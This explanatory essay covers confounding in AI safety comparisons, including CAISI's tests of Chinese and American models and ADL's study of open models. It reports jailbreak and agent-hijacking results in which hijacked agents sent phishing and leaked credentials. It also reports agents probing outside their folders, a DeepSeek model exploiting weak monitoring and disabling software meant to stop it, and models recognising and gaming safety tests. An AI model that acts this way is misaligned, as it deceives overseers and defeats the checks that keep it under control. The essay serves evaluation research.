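# Confounded comparisons in AI safety evaluations of models and evaluator groups

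## What confounding is and when it spoils a safety comparison

Confounding distorts a comparison between groups when the groups differ in some respect besides the one under study, and that other difference also affects the result. If coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often than other people, the reason may be that more of them smoke. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed the theory for questions like this one, where researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke.

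Published safety evaluations of AI models have the same problem. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves when something could go wrong, such as how often it helps with a request to build a weapon or hides a mistake from its user. The results are often published as comparisons between one developer's models and another's, or between a developer's own tests and an outsider's. Nobody formed these groups at random, so they differ in many ways at once.

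Two claims are common in AI safety evaluations, that one model family is safer than another and that uninvolved evaluators judge better than involved ones. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share central parts of their training. An evaluator may be an organisation, such as an institute that tests a model after its developer has, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the outputs of language models, sometimes including its own.

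### Descriptive and causal claims

"Family A is safer" can be a description or a causal claim. It may mean only that this product, as sold, complied less often with the harmful requests on this test. It may also mean that the developer's methods made the model safer, so that another developer who adopted them would get a safer model too. The sentence about evaluators has the same two readings. It may mean only that the outside testers' verdicts proved right more often, or it may mean that they did so because the testers were independent, and that the same people would have judged worse with a stake in the result.

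A buyer may need only the description. A hospital choosing between two assistants for its patient portal, for example, can go by the lower rate of harmful replies if the test prompts resemble what its patients will type and the vendor will supply the tested version with the same filters and settings. The hospital doesn't need to know whether that rate comes from careful training, a filter or a model too weak to carry out the request. The cause matters to a rival developer who wants to copy family A's methods, to a regulator who might require them, and to anyone who wants to predict how the next model in the family will behave. It also matters to a regulator thinking of making outside testing compulsory, because outside testers may have done better through skill or luck. The US government's comparisons of Chinese and American models are easily read both ways, as descriptions and as claims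 about causes.

Some researchers label their comparisons as descriptive rather than causal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does so for its comparison of ten leading models on capability, safety behaviour and governance, and states that causal conclusions would require a common protocol with fixed model versions. Readers may infer causation anyway. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave people sentences with invented terms, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben". When participants had to choose which thing caused the other, 87% of the answers named the first as the cause. Participants still preferred that answer when they could also choose a third factor as the cause of both. Cautious wording can even help an unsupported conclusion gain acceptance. In the experiment in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants rated a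 study's design and analysis more highly when the abstract used causally ambiguous language, and found its policy recommendations at least as well supported. Neither experiment was about AI, but "family A is associated with fewer harmful replies" has the same form as the sentences Gershman and Ullman tested.

### Potential outcomes and the estimand

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. If he would have been alive without the transplant, then the transplant caused his death. Zeus has two potential outcomes, death with the transplant and survival without it, and the effect on him is the contrast between them. Doctors can observe only one of the two, so researchers usually estimate an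 average effect over a population, which is the mean outcome if everybody had the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did.

Unlike doctors, AI testers can observe both potential outcomes for the same case, apart from the randomness in how models generate text, by sending one prompt to a model from family A and a model from family B. This is enough to find out which product behaves worse on those prompts, but not which developer's safety training works better. For that question, the unit is a whole model, and the missing outcome is how family A's model would have behaved if its developer had used family B's safety training, but nobody has built that model. For evaluators, the missing outcome is the score that the same evaluator would have given the same output without a stake in it. An experimenter can get close to this with an AI judge by running it twice with different information,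 but a company's safety team cannot judge its own model as though a rival had built it.

The estimand is the quantity that researchers want a comparison to estimate, and they should state it before they compute any number. For a safety claim, they should name the outcome, the two things under comparison and the population of prompts or tasks. "Safer" specifies none of these. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with a statistical method that infers hidden traits from answers to test items. Three factors explained most of the variance between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. A model family can rank high on one factor and low on another. "Judges better" is also vague, since an evaluator might miss fewer harmful outputs but condemn more harmless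 ones.

### Exchangeability and overlap

Once the estimand is fixed, one group's observed results have to substitute for the other group's missing outcomes. This works under exchangeability, the condition that the two groups would have had the same average outcomes if both had received the same treatment. Random assignment makes the groups exchangeable because it assigns units without regard to their likely outcomes. A confounder, which influences both a unit's group and its outcome, makes them no longer exchangeable.

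In the transplant example, doctors give scarce hearts to the patients in the worst condition, so transplant patients may die more often even if the operation helps. A researcher who knows each patient's condition can compare critical patients with other critical patients, and assume exchangeability within each group. But suppose the doctors also prefer nonsmokers, and nobody recorded smoking. Hernán and Robins point out that no check on the data can rule this out, because it would require knowing how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment, which nobody observed.

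Overlap, also known as positivity, is the condition that comparable units exist in both groups. If every critical patient gets a heart transplant, there are no critical patients without one to compare them with. Unlike a lack of exchangeability, a lack of overlap can show up in the data. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, distinguish combinations that a sample lacks by chance from combinations that cannot occur. Suppose that all the models with downloadable weights in a sample came from Chinese developers and all the closed ones from American developers. No calculation on that sample could separate the effect of openness from that of country, but a larger sample might include an American open model. A larger sample would not help if the missing combination were an outside tester who also wrote the model's training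 code, because no such tester can exist.

### A reversal, worked through

Suppose testers compare two model families on 1,000 prompts each. Some prompts are mild and others risky, and both families give harmful replies more often to the risky ones.

| | Family A: harmful replies | Family B: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompts | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Risky prompts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
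| All prompts | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Rate with equal shares of both kinds | 16% | 10.5% |

Overall, family B gave harmful replies almost four times as often as family A, even though B is safer on both mild and risky prompts. B looks worse because nine tenths of its prompts were risky, against one tenth of A's. The last row removes this difference by averaging the two rates with the same weights for both families, a step known as standardisation. Other weights would also work. With A's own mix, the rates are 4.8% for A and 2.9% for B, and with B's mix they are 27.2% and 18.1%. B is safer each time, but its lead ranges from 1.9 to 9.1 percentage points, so the mix of prompts has to be part of the estimand.

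Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace the paradox to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903, and attribute it to an overlooked confounder distributed unevenly between the groups.

Running the same list of prompts through every model prevents differences between users from confounding a safety comparison. Logs of real use don't have this protection, because people choose their own model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) analyses the case where some hidden state of the user influences both which model they pick and how the conversation turns out. For example, a model family with a reputation for laxity might attract the users with the worst intentions, and that alone would make its logs look bad.

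Averages can also hide harm when the groups are balanced, if changes in different contexts cancel out. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias makes its other biases worse. The researchers saw no such effect across all contexts combined, but when they split the results by context, bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had significantly worsened in ambiguous situations.

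More data would not have fixed the comparison in the table. With 1,000 prompts per family, B's overall rate is 13.3 points higher than A's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10.6 to 16.0. With 100,000 prompts per family in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 13.0 to 13.6. On an equal mix, B's rate is 5.5 points lower, far outside both intervals. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which prompts were sampled, but not for a rule that sends more of the risky ones to B. A bigger sample only measures the result of that rule more precisely. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* contains a formal counterpart. Its design combines plentiful usage logs with an experiment that yields unbiased outcomes and simulated replies from the models that the user did not choose. Under the paper's assumptions, the experiment and the simulation are enough to identify the target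 quantity, and the logs only add precision.

Sending every prompt to both families removes the confounder in the table, but the wording of a test can introduce others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study by Li and Qi in which a language model simulated subjects from two cultures. The researchers wrote in Chinese for the Chinese subjects and in English for the American ones, so any difference in the answers could come from culture or from language. The solution is a crossed design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, here both languages with both cultures.

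### When adjustment makes things worse

Subgroup results don't always deserve more trust than the total. *Causal Confirmation Measures* contrasts two medical examples. In one, kidney stone size influences both the choice of treatment and its success, so size is a confounder and the subgroup results are the ones to trust. In the other, the treatment changes blood pressure, which affects the outcome. Blood pressure is therefore a mediator, a step on the causal path from treatment to outcome. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's effect, so the overall figure is the right one. The numbers could be the same in both examples. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, accordingly treats the choice between combined and separate tables as a causal question that statistical criteria cannot settle.

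The best-known reversal depends on this choice. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley, in which 84% of men and 78% of women got in overall, although women did better in both faculties (97% against 91% in one, 33% against 20% in the other). A larger share of the women had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. To check whether admissions committees favoured men, we should compare within faculties. But being a man or a woman can influence which faculty someone applies to, so holding faculty constant would remove part of the explanation for why fewer women end up with places.

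Safety comparisons also have mediators. Suppose family A's developer puts a filter in front of its model to block risky requests. Comparing the families only on requests that get past the filter would ignore part of what makes A's product safe. That is a mistake if the estimand is the safety of the product, but sensible if it is the safety of the model alone.

Adjusting for a collider, a variable that two other variables both influence, also introduces bias. Selecting cases by a variable that both group and outcome affect creates an association between the two even where none existed. If developers publish their own safety tests mainly when the results are reassuring, and outside testers publish mainly when the results are alarming, then publication is a collider. Outside testers will seem stricter than developers in the published reports, even if both groups measure equally well and would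 have reached the same verdict on every model.

Researchers who cannot assign the groups themselves have several partial remedies. Matching means comparing only units that are alike on measured characteristics, such as models of similar size and age. A propensity score combines many measured characteristics into one number, the estimated probability that a unit with those characteristics belongs to a given group. Researchers can then match or weight units by that number. Neither technique accounts for unmeasured characteristics. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule assigns the treatment, as when an outage moves some users from one model to another. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, or how different an analysis choice would have to be, to change the conclusion. Formulas exist for the hidden confounder calculation.

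### A model family is a bundle of causes

Even with perfect adjustment, the claim itself has a problem, because "being a family A model" is not something anyone can do to a model. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland confined the word "cause" to what could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. The teaching notes *Causes* quote his later formula that causes are things units undergo, as opposed to attributes they possess. Hernán and Robins make a related point about obesity. In their example, Zeus might gain 20 kilograms by exercising less or by eating more, and have a fatal heart attack in only one of those cases. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how he gains the weight.

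Family membership is at least as vague, because it covers training data, model size, safety training, filters, the hidden instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, and release date. A question about how a model would behave "if it belonged to family A" could mean changing any of these. Random assignment can't separate them, because each model comes with all of its developer's choices.

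Judea Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* rejects Holland's restriction and counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can manipulate it. On that view, family membership may well cause safe behaviour. But a developer who wants to copy family A still has to know which part of the recipe to copy.

Political scientists met the same obstacle in studying race. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose separating race into its elements and describe two designs for studying them. One measures the effect of exposure to a cue about race. The other uses variation within a group to estimate the effect of an element that can change. The counterparts in AI testing are showing a judge identical text under different authors' names and testing one model with and without its filter.

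Model family can also confound comparisons of other things. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used a cohort design from epidemiology to follow 200 AI agents, built on nine models, through 18 tasks each. They tested whether agents that open unnecessary files in their own folder are more likely to later probe outside it. The underlying model might influence both habits, so the researchers treated it as a trait fixed at the start, like a person's genes, and adjusted for it along with the task and the number of commands so far. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high after an agent had opened unnecessary files, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 3.55. If the link is causal, preventing agents from opening those files would prevent about a quarter of the probing. Jiang and Colditz don't claim that it is causal, because they could adjust only for what they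 had measured, and they don't use the design to rank models.

### Four ways for a comparison to fail

The most systematic treatment of these problems for AI comes from König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Their subject is training research in general, with few examples from safety, but the causal reading of "family A is safer" is a claim about training. They start from the training recipe, meaning everything a developer controls in making a model, and define the effect of a change to it as

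τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the change, and y is the outcome, which could be a rate of harmful replies. The expression is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The ideal experiment would train many models with and without the change. Nobody can afford that at the size of today's leading models, so researchers use substitutes, such as comparing models that already exist.

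König and colleagues examine each substitute for four types of validity drawn from the social sciences. Statistical validity means the estimate is reliable despite a finite, noisy sample. Internal validity means the estimate reflects a real causal effect. External validity means the effect also holds for the recipe the researcher cares about. Construct validity means the treatment and outcome in the study match the ones in the question. They regard internal validity as the main weakness of comparisons between existing models.

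Calendar time can confound a comparison between models. Newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. They have new architectures, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data more and more closely to the benchmark tasks. Because both changes happened together, we can't separate their effects just by comparing old and new models. The same problem affects a safety comparison between a family released this autumn and one released last year, since safety training, filters and familiarity with public safety tests may all have changed in between.

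Selective publication of models adds a collider. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish the best score. A provider that can make many private attempts will then look better than its recipe warrants.

Adjusting for such confounders requires data that researchers mostly don't have. Few large models exist. Developers of closed models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret, and those who release their weights often don't disclose the mix of training data. A researcher with a dozen models and a hundred possible differences in how they were built has to leave most of those differences out of the analysis, which assumes that the omitted ones don't matter.

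Pooling many model families enlarges the sample but can hide how the effect of a training choice varies between them. König and colleagues point to research in which conclusions about the best training data flipped when other settings changed. A pooled estimate is an average over the families in the sample, so it holds for a particular family only if that family's effect equals the average. The same safety training might halve harmful replies in one family and barely change them in another. To detect such a difference, researchers would need several well-documented models from each family.

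## Direct comparisons of Chinese and American models

The best-known comparisons of model families by country come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI runs Chinese and American models through the same tests and publishes the rates side by side, without adjusting the safety results for other differences between the groups. It also serves a national interest, since its mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. NIST sets out this mandate under the centre's new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

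### The DeepSeek study of September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that publishes its models' weights (their learned numbers), so anyone with enough computing power can run them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how CAISI tested three of these models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The study used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI and its partners. Thirteen measured performance.

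One safety test used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of presenting requests so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests in this test, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Another test covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an incoming message. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

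Chance can't explain the 86-point gap in the jailbreaking result. NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests, but even with only 50 on each side, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 76 to 96 points. CAISI's choice of model also favoured DeepSeek, since R1-0528 was the most secure of the three. The hijacking result is harder to interpret, because a ratio of 12 could mean 48% against 4% or 1.2% against 0.1%. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives both rates for one task, in which the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the US models in 4%.

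CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, but officials and commentators soon applied the result more broadly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." One reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) was that the study confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", meaning models from the People's Republic of China in general.

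### What differed besides the country

Openness is the most obvious alternative explanation. All three DeepSeek models have open weights, while GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed, so customers can use them only through services that their developers control or license. Openness and national origin also tend to go together in the wider market. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the strength of Chinese developers in open-weight models and notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has also begun to release weights.

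The study could have used one of its American models, gpt-oss, to separate the effects of country and openness, because OpenAI had published the model's weights and its capability was not far from R1-0528's. In a table published with CAISI's later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss solved 42.6% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, against 44.6% for R1-0528. It scored 71.2% on graduate-level science questions, against 81.3% for R1-0528, and 49.5% on a hacking benchmark, against 35.5%.

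NIST's summary leaves unclear whether the safety tests included gpt-oss. It groups the American results under "U.S. reference models" for jailbreaking and "U.S. frontier models" for hijacking, without listing the models in either group, and the second label may well exclude gpt-oss. Ticong puts the American rates under public jailbreaks at 5 to 12%. If that range covers individual models and gpt-oss is one of them, then an open American model resisted about as well as the closed ones, and openness alone can't explain why R1-0528 did so badly. If gpt-oss was excluded, the tests compared only closed American models with open Chinese ones.

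*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compares gpt-oss-120B, the larger version of gpt-oss, with closed models. Direct attacks on agents built on gpt-oss-120B succeeded 70.0% of the time, and indirect attacks, as in hijacking, succeeded 32.8% of the time. These results were substantially worse than those of every closed model tested, including GPT-5.2. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.2, so neither the country nor the developer can explain the gap between them. But GPT-5.2 is newer, and a closed service can include filters that an open model lacks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to openness itself or, as the paper does, to safety training.

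*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an angry essay by Hartford, a developer of models without built-in refusals, also complains that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, three open model families from outside China. Hartford predicts that they would have shown a weakness of open models generally. He gives no measurements, but the request to include them is reasonable. He also attributes DeepSeek's jailbreaking result to lower spending on safety training. If he is right, the low spending is a mediator, which helps explain the result but doesn't make the models any safer. It would still be evidence against nationality as the explanation, because an American company that spent as little might have got the same result.

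Release dates probably matter less in this study. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, the same month as Opus 4 and about three months before GPT-5. The original R1 came out in January, though, so comparing it with GPT-5 confounds country of origin with about seven months of progress in the field.

Safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones, may also confound the comparison. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the vendors' services, but this can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If the American models did have filters in front of them, the filters could account for much of the gap. Suppose that an American model would have responded to 94% of the jailbroken requests, the same as R1-0528, and that a filter stopped 91.5% of those responses. The product would then have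 responded to 8%, and the filter would account for the whole gap.

CAISI documented its set-up more fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a later open-weight model from another Chinese company. The groups in that report's safety tests differed as follows.

| | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |
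| Weights | Closed | Open |
| How CAISI ran them | Through cloud services | GLM and DeepSeek from downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers |
| Safeguards outside the model | On, as for the public | None added |

The Chinese and American models do not overlap in whether their weights are open or whether they have outside safeguards, so no adjustment could separate the effects of those two traits from the effect of country. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the outside safeguards switched off. It could have measured how much of the American advantage came from those safeguards by running the safety tests on the same versions.

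Prompt format can also affect groups unequally. CAISI used the system prompts and other settings recommended by the open models' developers, and for mathematics it used a custom prompt from Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI does not report checking how prompt format affected the safety tests, where the effect could be smaller or larger.

### The case for testing models as users meet them

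CAISI chose the unequal set-up because it matches what people get. The public can use GPT-5.5 only with OpenAI's safeguards around it, whereas a company that downloads and runs GLM-5.2 gets the model without added safeguards. If CAISI had put its own filter in front of GLM-5.2, it would have tested a product that nobody had released. Users of open-weight models can also remove a model's refusals altogether, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such models.

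This is a good argument if the aim is to estimate how the product behaves as delivered, since filters and openness are then parts of the product. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) shows how to report such a comparison. It found closed models more secure than open ones as the basis for agents, and it warns that the result compares whole closed systems with bare open models.

Many people who use Chinese models don't run them on their own servers. Hartford distinguishes self-hosting from using DeepSeek's own app or API, and from using the model through another hosting company. Ticong reports 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hosted models. Any of these hosts could add filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the hosted services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards, and it didn't run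 them for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4.

The DeepSeek study therefore supports a claim about particular products at a particular time. In September 2025, a company that ran R1-0528 without adding filters had a system that was much easier to misuse and hijack than the American alternatives in the test, and it had good reason to add safeguards or buy something else. The data don't show whether R1-0528 would have done as badly behind OpenAI's filters, or whether DeepSeek's training methods were worse than those of an American developer who also released weights. They also don't cover Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

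### How the comparison changed in 2026

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring in its next report on DeepSeek. It measured capability and cost, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The report included no jailbreaking or hijacking results, so there was no new figure to compare with the 94%.

The GLM-5.2 assessment in July did include safety tests, and the results were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, across four malicious tasks and three ways of planting the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). Before the final test, it used a separate set of cases to choose the best attack for each model and situation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

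A model's resistance to known attacks can be misleading, because its developer may have trained against them. NIST describes an earlier case in which an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when testers developed new attacks for it. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions, with five runs, which may be why CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than earlier Chinese open-weight models.

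GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws in 10 tasks. The sample is small, and if the tasks were drawn at random, a model that refuses 26% of such tasks would still refuse none of the 10 about one time in twenty. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. A safety ranking would therefore depend on whether the tester asked openly malicious questions, assigned technical work or asked about biology.

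The difference between R1-0528's 94% and GLM-5.2's low rate on malicious hacking requests isn't reliable evidence of progress, because CAISI had changed how it chose jailbreaks and the two reports don't establish that the requests were the same. The July report's comparison of GLM-5.2 with the other Chinese models is sounder, because CAISI gave them all the same tests without added safeguards.

Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mainly measures how well the model can attack computer systems. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models achieved this on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated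 attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. If "safer" means less useful to an attacker, Kimi K3 was the safer model. The testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but this result can't be used to compare its safeguards with those of the American models. The testers had switched off the closed American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so they did not observe how often the public versions would have refused.

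The test also took place before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Chinese model can therefore be closed at launch and open soon afterwards. Evaluators could test such a model through the developer's service before the weights are published and from the weights afterwards. This would vary the form of release while holding the country constant, although the developer might also revise the model in between.

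AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. In long tasks, though, the model could still obey deceptive instructions, exploit weak monitoring and switch off software designed to stop it.

Even models from one developer in the same generation can differ widely. In the jailbreaking tests in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Individual Chinese models can also be more secure than American ones, as the open Kimi K2 Thinking was in *Breaking Agent Backbones* when compared with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

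A claim about "Chinese models" is an average over whichever models the testers included, and it quickly goes out of date. Someone who used the 2025 result to predict GLM-5.2's behaviour would have been wrong about its resistance to known hijacking attacks but roughly right about its answers to biology questions, at least relative to the American models. A claim that names the models, the tests and the month avoids this problem.

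Some of the apparent change in safety over time may instead reflect changes in how often models recognise tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were in a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. If models behave better when they recognise a test, American models could have looked safer in 2025 than they were, and newer Chinese models could look more improved than they are. CAISI's published comparisons don't adjust for test recognition.

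For censorship, in contrast, country is a plausible cause, because Chinese developers must comply with Chinese censorship law. The 2025 study found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ticong gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Using an expanded set of questions, CAISI later found a larger difference between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Even for censorship, the size of the gap between countries depends on the language of the prompts, so the estimand should specify that language.

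### Open and closed models in the Anti-Defamation League's study

In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared models by openness instead of country. It gave 17 open models the same 10 prompts, 10 times each, and collected 1,700 replies. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, instructions on making explosives, and the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. The ADL compared the open models with two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

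ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score" between 0 and 1:

Score = w₁R + w₂(1 − E) + (1 − w₁ − w₂)(1 − H).

R is the rate of refusal, E is the rate of evasion (giving harmful information behind a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only"), and H is the rate of harmful content. The weights w₁ and w₂ varied by prompt. A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that never refuses but always gives a harmless, corrective answer scores only 1 − w₁, even though ADL says a safe model should also engage and redirect users.

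OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 0.94, ahead of two open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 at 0.84 and Google's Gemma-3 at 0.57. But OpenAI's other closed model, GPT-5, scored only 0.75, below Phi-4. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.99, higher than either closed model, but ADL left it out of most of the final results as an outlier because it had refused nearly every prompt. That is a fair objection to the score, but the same formula also raised GPT-4o's score for refusing 82% of the time, and ADL kept GPT-4o as a benchmark for the open models. Excluding gpt-oss-20b also removed the study's only comparison between open and closed models from the same developer.

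The remaining groups differ in much more than openness. Some of the open models were tiny, such as a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had the lowest refusal rate and gave partly nonsensical answers. ADL doesn't report the system prompts or safety settings it used. There were 1,700 replies, but the comparison of open with closed models includes only two closed models, both from one company, and their scores differ by 0.19. More replies from the same two models would not establish how closed models in general behave.

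The scoring may also have favoured some models over others. ADL detected harmful content partly by searching for words such as "weapon", "racist" and "discriminate", which can also occur in a reply that explains why a stereotype is false. Its researchers also reviewed replies by hand, but acknowledge that they may have misclassified some. GPT-5 is more exposed to such errors than GPT-4o because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where older models refused. GPT-5 had a harmful-content rate of 26%, against 0% for GPT-4o, but ADL says that GPT-5's lower score may not mean that its answers were worse. Differential judge error, in which a scoring method makes mistakes at different rates for different models, can create a gap in scores between models that behave equally well.

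ADL calls its work an exploratory case study with a limited, unrepresentative sample, but it urges the US government to set strict controls on the deployment of open models. Several of the models supplied dangerous material, which gives some support for testing an open model before using it. The results don't establish that the models supplied this material because they were open. A high score in a chat test also doesn't necessarily carry over to other uses. While gpt-oss-20b refused almost everything ADL asked, the larger gpt-oss-120B failed against 70% of the direct attacks in *DTap*, where the model worked as an agent and the harmful tasks often looked like legitimate operations.

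## Comparisons that adjust for capability

A model's capability, meaning its general ability to reason, recall facts and carry out tasks, can raise or lower its score on a safety test. Models that know more do better on a test about common misconceptions. An agent that can complete few tasks of any kind looks safe on a test that counts completed harmful tasks. When one model family is more capable than another, a gap in their safety scores may therefore have little to do with what either developer did about safety.

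### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to measure the problem. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most:

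capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

B is the table of scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The resulting capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' safety ranking and their capability ranking, flipping some scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

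| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists the attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
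| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability, and they used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. One example is BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. On questions that don't give enough information to answer them, models' scores have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The correlation is 0.77 on questions that do contain the answer, because the model only has to read carefully. Google DeepMind had reported results on this second kind of question as a safety metric.

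The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's stated confidence is justified, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts:

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))].

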